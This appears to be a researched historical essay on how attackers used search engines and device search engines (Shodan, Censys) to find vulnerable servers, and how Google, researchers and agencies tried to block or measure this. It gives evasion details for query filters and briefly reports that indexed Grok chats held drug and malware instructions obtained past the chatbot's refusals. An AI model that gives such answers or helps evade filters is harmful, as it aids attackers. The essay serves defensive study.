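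*Google smacks down Santy worm* (Roberts, 2004) reports that antivirus companies credited Google with stopping Santy, because the worm could not scan for targets itself. Provos and colleagues were less sure. Their chart shows the first variant levelling off suddenly, and they suspected that the site from which new victims downloaded the worm had become overloaded. But F-Secure described the original worm as copying itself directly from one forum to the next, about 20 bytes at a time, with no central site to overload. Copies sometimes lost pieces, which would have slowed the spread. If F-Secure was right, Google's filter is the most likely reason that the first variant stopped.

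The relief lasted only a few days. *Google Nukes Santy Worm, But Threat Remains* (Naraine, 2004) reported that the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab was already warning on 22 December that the author could switch to another search engine. The worm's source code was also circulating, so anybody could make the change. By 26 December, Symantec had described a variant that used AOL and Yahoo (Festa, 2004, *Google worm targets AOL, Yahoo*). Other variants returned to Google, some through its Brazilian site. AOL got its results from Google and expected to benefit from Google's protection. Yahoo ran its own search engine and had to respond separately. It told Gray (2004, *Santy Worm Moves On*) that it had done so on 24 December.

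Provos and colleagues found that each of the three earliest Santy variants infected about 4,000 IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet. The second infected slightly more than the first. Google could stop a particular version, but doing so didn't noticeably reduce the number of addresses the next one infected.

### Forty thousand sites or four thousand machines

Newspapers reported far more victims. Gray wrote that Santy had defaced nearly 40,000 sites within hours. Search Engine Journal's *Santy Virus Used Google To Hack phpBB Forums* quoted a similar figure from the news site CNET, which had taken it from Microsoft's search statistics. People had searched for the defacement message and counted each hit as a victim. Tech Monitor's *worm uses google to hit thousands of php sites* reported that such a search returned 37,000 hits, suggesting "a similar number of infections".

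| Where the count came from | What it counted | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Test version of Microsoft's MSN Search | Hits it claimed for the defacement text | 29,000 to 37,000 |
| Yahoo | Hits it claimed | 2,030 |
| Official MSN Search | Hits it claimed | 785 |
| Google, 22 December | Defaced sites found | 202 |
| Test version of MSN Search | Hits a user could actually view | 153 |
| Google's engineers | IP addresses infected, per early variant | about 4,000 |

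Roberts collected the Yahoo and official MSN figures. The test version reported 29,000 hits, but when F-Secure paged through the results, they ended after 153. The large numbers were therefore search engine estimates that nobody had checked against a list of sites. They may also have counted pages rather than sites, and one forum can have thousands of pages. The small numbers are poor measures too, because the search engines had not yet revisited most of the damaged sites.

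The estimate of 40,000 sites could still be roughly right. One server, with one IP address, often hosts many websites, and the hosting company in Kurczaba's message found defaced pages on several sites at once. If the 4,000 servers hosted an average of ten sites each, Santy would have reached 40,000 sites. The real average is unknown, so this shows only that the two figures are compatible.

Counting defacements also misses some infections. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Institute told Roberts that the worm could not always overwrite a site's files and had not altered its earliest victims' pages. The count of about 4,000 is the most reliable figure for compromised machines, but it applies to each variant, and adding the variants together would count some servers more than once.

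### Blocking words

Google kept refusing certain searches after Santy. In February 2005, a user who searched for web addresses with the usual ending for pages written in PHP, phpBB's programming language, got a page headed "We're sorry", with a false warning that his computer seemed to be infected. In *Google getting smarter ?!?!*, Jacobson (2005) describes trying the same kind of search and getting the warning at first, but normal results on later attempts. Long told Route Fifty that 2005 was the first year he had seen Google trying to block such searches.

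Bayora (2005), in *Google as Application FireWall*, reported that people got around the block on phpBB's page name by respelling it or breaking it into pieces. Google then blocked those versions too. A looser wording still returned 5.89 million results, and Yahoo reported 14.4 million for a search on the page name. Bayora wanted Google to publish rules explaining what it blocked and why. He also predicted that worm authors would start making broad searches and picking out the useful results themselves, which would put more load on the search engine than the original queries had.

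Publishing the blocking rules would have helped people with innocent searches, but worm authors would have read them too. Keeping the rules secret gained Google little because an attacker, as in Swire's model, could keep rewording a query with almost no effort until one worked.

Search companies could also withdraw a feature from everyone. In March 2007, Microsoft removed its search engine's operator for searching within web addresses and two others for searching links. According to Bishop Fox's timeline, it did so to prevent searches for vulnerable sites. The timeline also lists Google's decision in December 2006 to stop issuing new keys to the interface that most Google hacking tools used. Some tools kept working with difficulty until Google closed the interface in 2009, and the timeline describes these years as stagnant for Google hacking. It does not give security as Google's reason,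 but restricting the interface seems to have hindered automated searching more than the word blocks did.

### From a CAPTCHA to automatic signatures

Google's engineers wanted a system that could respond to a new worm without anyone having to rush out a filter. Provos and colleagues described a three-stage system for this.

The search engine first looks for IP addresses that are behaving oddly. Provos and colleagues did not disclose the exact test, but they gave an example based on word frequency. Worms add random numbers and version numbers to their queries so that each search returns new targets, and these terms are rare in ordinary searches. The engine could score each query by its rarest word and flag an address that sends too many queries containing rare words. It then asks the user at that address to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that was easy for a person but hard for a program. If the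 address keeps searching without solving it, the engine saves the queries as samples of the worm's traffic.

This stage can start before anyone knows what the worm is, but it treats everyone behind one address as a single user. Google's *The reason behind the "We're sorry..." message* (2007) drew complaints from schools, libraries and companies whose staff shared one or two internet addresses. One commenter ran a network like this for about 15,000 people. Another redirected all Google requests from a network of about 2,500 users to Microsoft's search engine. Some of the affected networks may have had an infected machine, but the commenters who checked said they found none.

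The second stage turns the saved samples into a *query signature*, a pattern that matches the worm's queries and can block them whatever address they come from. Provos and colleagues adapted Polygraph, a system for recognising worms that change their appearance. They tested it on a Santy variant from 2005, using about one million suspicious queries and ten million ordinary ones from the previous day.

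The program found 56 pieces of text that each appeared in at least 5% of the suspicious queries. It wrote each query as a sequence of these pieces, then repeatedly merged pairs of sequences, keeping only the pieces they shared in the same order. For example, merging *v, w, x, y, v* with *a, w, x, z, v* gives *w, x, v*. Each merge produces a pattern that matches more of the worm's queries but may also match ordinary ones, so the program chose the merges whose patterns matched the fewest ordinary queries. This took about 25 minutes on 85 machines.

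One resulting signature matched about 75% of the suspicious queries and none of the ten million ordinary ones. A sample of this size can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 3 in ten million. At that rate, a search engine answering a hypothetical 200 million queries a day would wrongly refuse 60 of them. Provos and colleagues were concerned instead that the signature was broader than necessary, since the method did not favor a narrower signature when a broad one matched no ordinary queries.

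### Why signatures failed

Polygraph relies on the fact that an exploit can't change completely. However a worm disguises itself, some of the data it sends must stay the same or the attack won't work. A search query has no such fixed part. phpBB forums printed many standard phrases, and a search for almost any of them returned much the same list of forums. (AI companies would later have a similar problem with filters that look at the wording of a request.)

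Provos and colleagues collected variants of the Santy worm between August 2005 and May 2006 and found that, on average, 484 lines of code differed between variants. The most common changes were to the search queries and the download sites, and people kept modifying some variants for more than six months. Eventually some infected machines took their queries from an operator in a chat channel, who could change the wording in seconds, while Google's program needed 25 minutes to produce a new signature.

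Provos and colleagues concluded that the first two stages could keep a worm from overloading the search engine but could not keep it from spreading. Preventing overload benefited Google, but forum owners gained much less, and many didn't know they had anything to fix. Most webmasters whose servers Santy had taken over never noticed, and they left the hole open.

### Filtering by results

The third stage filters by a query's results instead of its wording. A search worm can't spread if it never receives a vulnerable target, so Provos and colleagues proposed *index-based filtering*. While indexing the web, the search engine tags each page that shows signs of coming from a vulnerable server, such as an old version number. The tag takes up only one bit per page, which limits the extra storage needed for an index of billions of pages.

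When a query arrives, the engine counts the results, n, and the tagged results, e, and notes the number of different hosts, h, that the tagged results come from. It treats the query as a worm's if both

e/n ≥ α and h ≥ β

where α and β are thresholds that the search engine chooses. Provos and colleagues recommended an α between 0.3 and 0.7 and a β between 3 and 10. If a query meets both conditions, the engine removes the tagged pages and returns the rest, so that a person flagged by mistake still gets something.

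Suppose α is 0.5 and β is 5, and a worm's query returns 50 results, of which 40 are tagged pages on 36 hosts. The tagged share, e/n, is then 0.8 and the number of hosts, h, is 36, so the query meets both conditions and the worm receives only the ten untagged pages. Rewording the query won't help if the new query returns the same forums.

Suppose a member of an outdated forum searches that forum for an old discussion. All 50 results carry the tag, so e/n is 1, but they come from one host. Since h is below 5, the engine returns all of them. The filter needs β because without it, nobody could use Google to search a site that had fallen behind on its updates.

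The filter treats a query as a worm's only if it meets both conditions, so a worm can escape by staying under either threshold. Provos and colleagues pointed out that a worm that keeps h below β gets only a few hosts from each query, which limits the damage. But a worm that keeps e/n below α can get more. With α at 0.5, a broader search could return 24 tagged pages among 50 results, on as many as 24 hosts, and the filter would let them all through. Lowering α to 0.3 would cut the maximum to 14, but it would also catch more ordinary searches on subjects that people mostly discuss on old forums.

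Provos and colleagues also acknowledged that nobody can tag pages for a zero-day in advance, because the search engine's operator doesn't yet know which software has the flaw. The first two stages would have to slow the worm until someone identified it. The filter was much better suited to Santy, since Google could have tagged the unpatched forums during the month between the fix and the outbreak.

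The search engine can't drop every page it tags as vulnerable from its index, because a forum running outdated software may contain the only answer to somebody's question. Worms like MyDoom.O, which search for e-mail addresses, need a further check because addresses appear on far more pages than vulnerable software does. For these worms, the engine would remove any result if the short extract shown with it contained an address.

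In the cost formula, the filter raises f for every wording of a query on one search engine, while a signature raises it for only one wording. The attacker can still switch to another search engine, as Santy's creators did, unless that engine uses the same filter. Site owners could get some of the same effect on every search engine by changing a few keywords on their pages, which *Characterizing Google Hacking* (2014) found would defeat 65.5% of the attacks it studied. This hides the site from the query but doesn't fix the flaw.

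### When partial blocking helps the worm

Blocking most of a worm's searches can be worse than blocking none. Provos and colleagues simulated a variant, Santy.C, that made each victim download the worm from a central site. The worm checked whether a server was already infected only after the download, so searches that returned infected servers caused more and more pointless downloads. When the search engine blocked nothing, these downloads overloaded the central site and the outbreak stalled.

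They then added an anomaly detector that let each infected server make a few searches before cutting it off. Servers that could no longer search also stopped causing repeat downloads, which kept the central site working for new victims. Across thirty runs of each version, the median number of infected machines was twice as high with the detector.

The result depends on a mistake in Santy.C's design. A worm that copied itself directly from server to server, or checked for an earlier infection before downloading anything, would not have overloaded a central site, so Google's blocking could not have helped it by reducing that load. The simulation also covers only four hours, and a person watching the outbreak might have shut down the central site. It still shows that the share of queries blocked is a poor measure of success, because Google would have reported a large reduction in worm traffic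 while the number of victims doubled.

### Whether Google used the index filter

No public evidence shows that Google put the index filter into service. In the paper, Provos and colleagues sometimes write as if it were running. They "show how we prevent worm propagation" without signatures, say they use a single bit for the tag, and call their thresholds "empirical good values". Elsewhere they only "propose" it. They report detailed measurements for the signatures but none for the filter, so a trial on part of the index seems more likely than a working service.

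Google seems to have filtered by search terms, though one earlier remark suggests that it filtered by results. In December 2004 an AOL spokesman told Festa that Google was returning only results from sites that were not vulnerable to Santy. But he did not work for Google, and F-Secure had described a filter based on search terms a week before. The blocks that users ran into two months later also depended on wording.

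In its later statements, Google mentioned only the older methods. In its 2007 post, it cited the paper and called the CAPTCHA page "one of our mechanisms" against search worms, but didn't mention an index filter. Search Engine Roundtable later reported an exchange in which a Google employee told users that their searches sometimes happened to match the patterns worms used. The employee suggested adding another word to get past the block, which would make little sense if the decision to block a search depended on its results.

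Researchers could also still find vulnerable sites through search years later. The 2014 study used Google hacking queries to collect potentially vulnerable websites, and Toffalini, Abbà and colleagues (2016), in *Google Dorks*, described attackers still using crafted queries to identify the software behind a site. A filter limited to a few dangerous flaws could have gone unnoticed, but a general one would have made both kinds of search much harder.

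## 2006 to 2016: measuring malicious searches and removing pages from results

The Santy worm proved that a program could pick its victims through Google. There was only anecdotal evidence on whether ordinary criminals often did the same until Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton searched the visitor records of hacked websites. They presented their results in 2009 and published a longer version in 2011.

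### What the visitor records showed

Moore and Clayton studied phishing, in which criminals copy a bank's login page to collect passwords. The longer version of their study, *The Impact of Public Information on Phishing Attack and Defense* (2011), classified 116,193 phishing sites reported between October 2007 and March 2008. In 75.8% of cases, the criminals had broken into somebody else's web server and added their page to it.

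When someone clicked on a search result in those years, the browser usually sent the site the search terms. Many sites ran Webalizer, a program that summarises records of these visits, and left the summaries where anyone could read them. Moore and Clayton collected summaries from 2,486 hacked sites, of which 1,320 recorded at least one search. Most of the searches were innocent, or were for music or pornography. But on 204 sites they found searches whose only plausible purpose was to find a machine to break into.

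These malicious searches were of three kinds. Searchers reached 126 sites by looking for a program with a known flaw. They reached 56 by looking for existing phishing pages, on the theory that if one criminal could get into a server, others could too. They reached 47 by looking for a "shell", a control page that intruders leave on a server so that they can upload more files. Some sites were reached by more than one kind of search.

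One chat site shows the usual pattern. A fake Lloyds TSB page appeared on it on 30 November 2007. Two days later, somebody reached the site by searching for the name and version of the program it ran. Within another 48 hours, the site was also hosting a fake US Bank page in a different folder. The following April, it was still 13th of 696 results for that search.

For 25 sites, Moore and Clayton had records from just before a second break-in. The malicious search came on an earlier day than the break-in at four sites, on the same day at 20, and on a later day at only one. This is good evidence that the searches and break-ins were connected. But the records were daily, so they can't show which came first at those 20 sites. Someone looking for existing phishing pages could have arrived after the new page went up.

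The paper attributes at least 18% of the break-ins to search. Moore and Clayton based this figure on the 1,085 sites quiet enough for even a single search to show up in Webalizer, which listed only the 20 most common searches. They found malicious searches on 189 of these sites, which is 17.4%, although the paper gives 17.6% and rounds it up. Dividing the 204 sites with malicious searches by the full 2,486 would give only 8%, because it would count sites with no recorded searches as if nobody had searched for them and would miss single malicious searches on busy sites.

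They say "at least" because a criminal who used an automated tool or pasted the address into his browser left no search words behind. But 18% may also be too high. Searches for phishing pages or shells find servers that someone has already broken into, so they can't explain a first break-in. If searches for flawed programs were as common among the 189 sites as among the 204, only about 11% of the 1,085 sites had a recorded search that could have led a criminal to a server no one had broken into yet.

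In 2008 Dark Reading's *Phishers Enlist Google 'Dorks'* had reported a much larger figure, that 75% of a large sample of phishing sites came from about 750 such searches. Moore and Clayton checked with the researcher, John LaCour, and learned that he had been misquoted. He had collected 750 searches from hacker forums and had separately found that 75% of phishing attacks used hacked machines. He had not established how many of those attacks began with a search.

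### Sites that criminals broke into again

Moore and Clayton also asked whether sites found through search were more likely to be broken into again. They counted a new phishing page on the same site as a separate break-in if it appeared at least a week after the last one. In 83% of these cases the page was in a different folder, which suggests a different attacker.

*Evil Searching*, the researchers' summary of the 2009 version on Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that criminals broke back into 20% of the sites with malicious searches within four weeks and nearly 50% within six months, compared with about 10% and 20% of all phishing sites. The researchers acknowledge a selection problem, since owners who leave their visitor records public may be careless about security in general. Slides from Clayton's (2009) talk, *Searching for evil, and what we find*, allow a fairer comparison because they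 separate the sites with open records by whether a malicious search appeared.

| Sites | Broken into again within 4 weeks | Within 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| All phishing sites | 9% | 19% |
| Open records, no malicious search | 14% | 29% |
| Open records, malicious search | 19% | 48% |

After 24 weeks, the rate for sites with malicious searches was 29 percentage points higher than for phishing sites in general. The rate for sites with open records but no such searches was also 10 points higher, so search might account for the other 19 points. The longer version of the paper followed the 1,085 quieter sites for up to three years and found a smaller gap of 12 points after one year (46% against 34%).

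Even this gap may not be entirely due to search. A site running a well-known program with a well-known flaw is also easy to find by scanning, so criminals might have come back without using Google. Each new break-in also leaves another phishing page, which attracts people who search for phishing pages, so repeated break-ins may have caused some of the searches.

The researchers also tested whether publishing a list of hacked sites made criminals more likely to return to them. PhishTank, a volunteer project, publishes the addresses of phishing pages, while most companies keep their lists private, partly because criminals might use them to find targets. Moore and Clayton compared 59,593 sites that PhishTank listed when they were first hacked with 41,142 that it missed. Within three months, criminals had returned to about 11% of the listed sites and 16% of the others. The 2009 version of the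 paper found little difference, but with more data the risk for listed sites was 25% lower.

They attribute this to the list reaching people who could clean up the sites, since PhishTank let internet providers look up the phishing pages on their own networks. In Swire's model, the disclosure helped defenders more than attackers. However, the sites listed on PhishTank were not a random sample. A page that criminals advertised in millions of e-mails was more likely to be reported, and probably also more likely to come to its owner's attention in other ways.

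### Bing's logs as an early warning

Moore and Clayton doubted that search engines could block malicious queries with a list. They thought the list would be costly to maintain, criminals would change their wording, and search companies had little to gain. Meanwhile, John, Yu and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Washington were trying to compile such a list automatically. *Searching the Searchers with SearchAudit* (2010) used three months of sampled logs from Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

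The SearchAudit system started from 500 malicious queries posted on a hacker website. Of these, 122 appeared in the logs for February 2009, sent from 174 internet addresses. SearchAudit collected all other queries sent from those addresses on the same day, on the assumption that someone who sends one malicious query will send others. It left out addresses that seemed to be shared by many ordinary users. This gave 800 different queries.

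SearchAudit then looked for wording that the queries had in common and turned it into patterns, which could also match versions with a different country or an extra word. It discarded patterns general enough to catch ordinary searches. The remaining patterns matched 3,560 different queries from 1,001 addresses. When the researchers used these as a new starting point, the number of addresses rose to about 40,000, and further rounds added little.

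Over the three months, SearchAudit found more than four million different queries, but around 200 patterns covered them all. About 80% of the queries came from December 2009, when one group of machines kept adding random dictionary words to its searches. About 43% of the searches came from spammers looking for forums where they could post advertisements, rather than sites to break into.

John and colleagues had no definitive list of malicious queries to check the results against, so they looked for signs of automation. In 98.8% of the searches SearchAudit caught, the sender had cookies switched off, compared with 2.7% of ordinary searches. (A cookie is a small file that lets a website recognise a returning browser.) This check is partly circular, because they had also used cookies to decide how general a pattern could be. Better evidence is that 73% of the queries led to pages on 50 sites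 that discussed such searches, mostly security blogs and hacker forums.

About 5% of the websites in the results were on lists of known phishing or malware sites, a far higher share than in the comparison groups. John and colleagues then sent a harmless piece of unexpected text to 14,500 pages, and 12% handled it in a way that suggested a visitor could send commands to the site's database. They did not confirm the flaw, because doing so would have meant breaking in.

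SearchAudit could also recognise queries before anyone had published them. The researchers tested this by giving it only the 100 queries that had appeared on the hacker website before 2009. It found all 22 of the others in the February logs, some of them months before they were posted. With this early warning, a search company could alert the owners of the sites in the results, or withhold the results, before an attack began. At the time, phishing lists typically added a page only after criminals had sent the e-mails advertising it.

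The test used only twenty-two queries, and they came from the same website as the first hundred, so people with similar habits may have written them. A careful attacker who used fresh machines and unusual wording would be harder to catch, although John and colleagues pointed out that a careless attacker who used the same words might still expose him. They did not test whether warnings would have led site owners to fix anything. Moore and Clayton were pessimistic about this because a malicious search may return thousands of sites of which only a handful are exploitable, and in most countries it is illegal to find out which by attacking them.

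The same team later used malicious queries to generate decoy pages that would attract people searching for vulnerable servers (John, Yu and colleagues, 2011, *Heat-seeking Honeypots*). The pages were on an obscure part of a university network, but they drew more than 44,000 visits from attackers in three months.

### Making a site harder to recognise

Site owners can also change what search engines index. The simplest step is to remove version numbers, but Moore and Clayton saw little benefit in this. Most of the malicious searches they found were for a particular program, and few included a version number. Hiding the version also doesn't protect against an attacker who tries all his exploits on every site he finds, and administrators use version numbers to find the copies that need updating.

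Many owners hid version numbers anyway. *Herding Vulnerable Cats* (2017), a study of 442,684 web domains at 1,259 hosting companies, found that 66% of the control panels used to manage websites concealed their version. Of the panels the researchers discovered, 70% ran unpatched software.

Toffalini and colleagues wanted to hide the program itself. They sorted the 5,143 queries then in the Google Hacking Database by the clue each one used. In 89.5% of them, the clue was either a line naming the software, such as "Powered by" and a product name, or a recognisable part of the page's web address. The share of queries that relied on lines naming the software fell from almost 60% in 2010 to around 20% in 2015, probably because site owners had started deleting those lines. Web addresses are harder to change because the program depends on them.

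Their solution was an add-on for Apache, a common web server program. Suppose thousands of shops run the same software and all have a folder called "shopadmin". The add-on scrambles that part of the address using a random string created when the owner installs it, so the folder appears in Google under a different name for each shop, such as "x7kq". When a search engine's crawler requests the normal address, the server redirects it to the scrambled one. When a customer clicks on the scrambled address, the server translates it back. The string only has to stop one query from finding every shop, so it doesn't need to be secret.

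Toffalini and colleagues tried scrambling web addresses on two test sites running popular software. Google, Bing and three other search engines indexed only the scrambled addresses, and searches for the usual addresses no longer found the sites.

They then showed that an attacker could find sites to target without searching for addresses or product names. All sites built with the same software share some ordinary words in their menus and forms, and the researchers' program could find combinations of these words that identified the software. When they tested this on WordPress, the most popular website software, 93.8% of the results they checked were WordPress sites, nearly as many as with a search for the product line. Such queries contain nothing suspicious, so a search engine would have great difficulty blocking them by their wording. This supports Provos and colleagues' decision to filter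 by results.

To block these queries, Toffalini and colleagues inserted invisible characters at random places inside the template's words. Visitors see normal text, but search engines index broken fragments that differ from site to site. Four search engines could no longer find the test page by the altered words, though they could still find it by its actual content. The test covered only one page, and a search engine could defeat the method by ignoring invisible characters.

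Someone who visits a site can still identify the program it runs, even if that program is hidden from search engines. USENIX, an association for computing researchers, describes tools that identify a site's program and version from its files and behaviour. An attacker who uses them needs his own list of sites and time to visit each one. Toffalini and colleagues argued that this extra work would prevent most automated attacks. In the cost formula, their defence raises f from almost nothing to the cost of running a crawler and leaves q unchanged. That cost was a significant obstacle for a petty criminal in 2016, but it has fallen since.

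Few owners fixed the flaw itself, even after a break-in. *Hacking is not random* found that owners later updated fewer than 5% of hacked WordPress sites. Criminals hacked the updated sites again about half as often as the rest, though updating may explain only part of the difference, because owners who update may also take other precautions. Vasek also found, to her surprise, that servers with outdated software were less likely to be hacked in the first place than those with current versions, possibly because criminals write exploits for the versions most people use.

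### Taking a page out of the results

Website owners have three main ways to keep a page out of search results. They can use robots.txt to ask crawlers not to read the page, or add a "noindex" instruction to ask search engines not to list it. They can also send the search company a removal request, which takes effect faster but may be temporary. Google's removal tool hides a page for about six months, after which it can reappear unless the owner has taken it down or restricted access.

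The first two methods can interfere with each other. If another website links to a page, Google may list the page's address even though robots.txt blocks its crawler from reading the contents. Adding a noindex instruction to the page won't remove the listing, because the blocked crawler can't read the instruction. The owner has to unblock the crawler before the page will disappear from the results.

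A delisted page remains on the owner's server, where anyone with the address can open it. It may still appear in other search engines or in the Internet Archive, which keeps old copies of web pages. Until 2024, Google also offered saved copies of many pages. Device search engines find machines without relying on web links, so removing a page from Google does not affect them. The reliable solution is to delete the page or require a password. Delisting is then useful for clearing what remains in the results.

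Search companies can also remove or flag hacked sites without being asked. By 2008, Google was stopping users from clicking through to sites that spread malware until the owners had cleaned them up. Losing visitors gives the owner of a busy site a strong reason to act. Moore and Clayton thought the same approach would do little against phishing, because the pages were often on half-abandoned sites whose owners would not miss the traffic. Once an owner deleted the phishing page, the site would return to the results with the original flaw unfixed. They preferred that website safety-rating services mark down any site that had hosted phishing and that a malicious search could still find, since criminals would return to about half of these sites within a year.

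### The 2014 bulletin and the Bowman Avenue dam

In July 2014 the US Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center sent police and other public-safety staff a bulletin about "Google dorking". It gave two examples. In October 2013, attackers had searched for websites running a flawed message-board program and broken into 35,000 of them. In 2011, someone had used Google to find a university file server with the personal details of about 43,000 people.

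The second example, Yale, was less of an attack than the bulletin suggested. The file had been on an open server, and it became easy to find when Google began indexing servers of that type. Yale said at the time that it had no sign anyone had misused the information. The bulletin gave organisations sensible but familiar advice to keep sensitive material offline, run the known queries against their own sites, and use robots.txt and Google's removal tools.

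Two years later, the Bowman Avenue dam became the standard example of what a search could lead to. The dam is a small flood-control structure in Rye, a suburb of New York City. In March 2016, federal prosecutors unsealed an indictment that charged seven Iranians over attacks that flooded American banks' websites with traffic. One of the seven, Hamid Firoozi, was also charged over the dam. Prosecutors alleged that he had repeatedly entered its control system between 28 August and 18 September 2013. He could see water levels, temperatures and the position of the sluice gate. He could normally have operated the gate too, but staff had disconnected it for maintenance.

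Prosecutors did not say in the indictment how Firoozi found the dam. The Wall Street Journal reported a few days later that he had used Google, citing people familiar with the investigation. That may well be right, but prosecutors never had to prove it because Firoozi was in Iran and did not stand trial. The case is therefore weak evidence about search but better evidence about exposure, because according to the charges, someone in another country could reach the dam's control system over the internet for three weeks.

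### Shared chatbot conversations

In 2025, AI companies had to get their own pages removed from search results. ChatGPT users could create a public link to a conversation and tick a checkbox to make it "discoverable" by search engines. At the end of July, Fast Company reported that Google had indexed nearly 4,500 of these conversations, some of which discussed health problems or other private matters. OpenAI withdrew the option within days, saying it gave people too many chances to share things by accident, and began working with search companies to remove the pages.

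The conversations soon became hard to find through Google, but copies had already spread. 404 Media reported that a researcher had downloaded almost 100,000 of them, and others turned up in the Internet Archive. OpenAI could act faster than most site owners because it controlled the pages and had the search companies' attention, but it could not recall the copies.

Anthropic's Claude had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Forbes found several hundred shared Claude conversations in Google's results that September. Anthropic said it blocked Google's crawler and that the pages appeared because users had posted the links elsewhere, which is the weakness of robots.txt described above.

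In August, Forbes had reported that Google had indexed far more conversations with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. There were over 370,000, many from users who didn't realise that sharing a link would make the conversation searchable. In a few of them, Grok had given instructions for making drugs or writing malware. Normally, each person who wants a forbidden answer has to get past the chatbot's refusals, but once one person has done so and a search engine has indexed the conversation, others can find the answer by searching for it.

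## 2009 to 2023: search engines for devices and the decision to keep them open

In 2009 the programmer John Matherly launched Shodan, a search engine that lists machines instead of web pages. It can find a factory controller that has no web page, so removing results from Google doesn't hide the controller. People used Shodan to find webcams, traffic lights and the control systems of water plants, and in 2013 CNN called it "the scariest search engine on the Internet". The US government approached the machines' owners rather than pressing Matherly to restrict Shodan, and the search engine stayed open.

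### Trying every address

A device search engine finds machines by trying internet addresses directly, whereas a web search engine finds new pages by following links from pages it has already found. Every machine on the public internet has a numerical address, and the older addressing system, which most exposed devices still use, has only about 4.3 billion addresses. A machine offers its services on numbered ports, usually port 80 for a web page and port 22 for a remote login.

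*Impact of the Shodan Computer Search Engine on Internet-Facing Industrial Control System* (Bodenheim, 2014), a thesis for the US Air Force Institute of Technology, describes how Shodan found devices. It picked an address and a port at random, tried to connect, and picked again if nothing answered. When a machine answered, Shodan saved the reply, called a *banner*, which often names the product and its software version. It also recorded the machine's address, port and approximate location, so a user could search for one model of controller in one country. As with Google, searching doesn't alert the targets.

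Censys, which computer scientists at the University of Michigan launched in 2015, works similarly. It looks for open ports, then exchanges enough data with each service to identify it (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, *Censys*, 2025). It compares the replies with about 10,000 known patterns to work out who made a device, what software it runs and which known flaws it may have. Censys rechecks these listings at least once a day.

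Owners have less control over device search engines than over web search, since cameras have no "noindex" instruction. Some owners try to hide a service by moving it to an unusual port. Matherly (2015), in *Don't Be Clever*, counted about 8,000 computers that anyone could control remotely without a password, and half of them did not use the usual port. Nearly all of those used the next port instead, and Shodan still found them.

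The listings contain many errors, because internet providers reassign addresses and scanners misread replies. Durumeric and colleagues, who work for Censys, checked samples from several engines in 2024 and found that 92% of Censys's listings were still correct, compared with 68% of Shodan's and 10% of those from ZoomEye, a Chinese engine. Shodan also labelled about 216,000 machines as running CODESYS, a system for industrial controllers, when only about 2,600 did. An attacker who relied on that label would have had to sort through more than 80 listings to find each real CODESYS machine, so f, the effort of finding a target, was still well above zero for machines of that kind.

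### ICS-CERT goes to the owners

The Industrial Control Systems Cyber Emergency Response Team (ICS-CERT), part of the Department of Homeland Security, issued a public alert about Shodan in October 2010. Several researchers had used the search engine to find control systems that anyone could reach, some of them with default passwords that were easy to look up online. The alert, *Control System Internet Accessibility* (2010), warned that Shodan had greatly reduced the resources needed to find such systems. All of its recommendations were for the systems' owners, whom it advised to put the systems behind firewalls, secure remote access and remove default accounts.

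A second alert in December, ICS-CERT's *Control System Internet Accessibility (Update A)* (2011), described several cases from that year. In February, the researcher Rubén Santamarta used Shodan to find remote access links to control systems at several utilities. In April, ICS-CERT received reports of 75 exposed devices, mostly in the water sector. In September, another researcher, Eireann Leverett, reported several thousand more, and ICS-CERT brought in about 63 other response teams to help reach the owners. The alert also pointed out that owners could use the same search tools to check for their own exposed devices.

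ICS-CERT issued the third alert in February 2012, after researchers released exploits for controllers from General Electric, Rockwell, Schneider and Koyo. Some of the exploits worked as modules for Metasploit, a widely used library of ready-made exploits. Political activists were also posting the addresses of exposed control systems and inviting others to visit them. ICS-CERT's *Increasing Threat to Industrial Control Systems (Update A)* warned that someone with both a device search engine and these exploits could get into control systems with "significantly less effort than ever before". Both f and K in the cost formula were falling at the same time.

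An update to this alert, apparently from October 2012, added its best-known number, the more than 500,000 devices related to control systems that researchers had listed using Shodan. Bodenheim identifies the researchers as Bob Radvanovsky and Jake Brodsky, whose Project SHINE ran more than 700 different searches. ICS-CERT and outside experts later narrowed the list to about 7,200 devices, so the 500,000 figure was not a count of vulnerable control systems.

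ICS-CERT did not ask Matherly to restrict Shodan or remove listings in any of these alerts or updates. In the last update, it even encouraged owners to search Shodan for their own products. Officials could have asked him privately, but there is no public sign that they did, and Matherly spoke at a Homeland Security conference on control systems in June 2014. ICS-CERT also had a practical reason to want Shodan open, because researchers were using it to find systems whose owners the agency then warned.

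This approach depended on reaching the owners, which was often difficult. Matherly explained in 2015 that a device's address may reveal only which internet provider it uses. About a tenth of the devices using Modbus, a common industrial protocol, were on Verizon's mobile network. An attacker, however, can target a controller without knowing who owns it.

### Accounts, fees and vetting

Matherly did limit how many results users could see. He told CNN in 2013 that Shodan showed ten results to visitors without an account and fifty to those with one, and that anyone who wanted more had to pay and explain their purpose. A payment can help police trace a user, which may deter some criminals, but others could use somebody else's account. Trend Micro's *Uncovering IoT Threats in the Cybercrime Underground* reports that criminals were offering Shodan accounts for sale.

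Shodan also sold some of its most sensitive material. In *Revealing the Black Box of Device Search Engine*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2024) counted 904,303 images from cameras and remote desktops that Shodan offered as a paid service. Seven of the ten searches with the most user votes were for live webcams. Charging for the images kept out casual users but also gave Shodan a reason to collect more.

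Censys was initially open to anyone for non-commercial use. Some companies put its data into their own products, and the staff worried that attackers would use it too. Censys started requiring researchers to apply for access, and between 2018 and 2024 it processed 959 requests and admitted 1,221 people. Applicants had to propose a clear research plan, intend to publish their results, and work independently or for a university or non-profit.

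Durumeric and colleagues found the programme harder to run than they had expected. Established academics were easy to check, but most applicants were students or independent researchers with no public reputation. The staff struggled to tell a badly written proposal from an invented one. Some malicious users gained access and used it to look for vulnerable systems. For doubtful cases, Censys created levels of access that delay the data or leave out information about known flaws and control systems. It now withholds that information from its other users too, unless they have a specific need for it. AI companies would face the same difficulty when they began vetting people who wanted stronger hacking capabilities.

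### Asking not to be scanned

Censys publishes the addresses it scans from so that owners can block them, and it will stop scanning a network if the owner asks. By 2025 it was excluding the networks of only 39 organisations, which held 0.03% of public addresses. An owner who knows enough to ask probably also knows enough to install a firewall, while the people who most need help don't know that their device is exposed.

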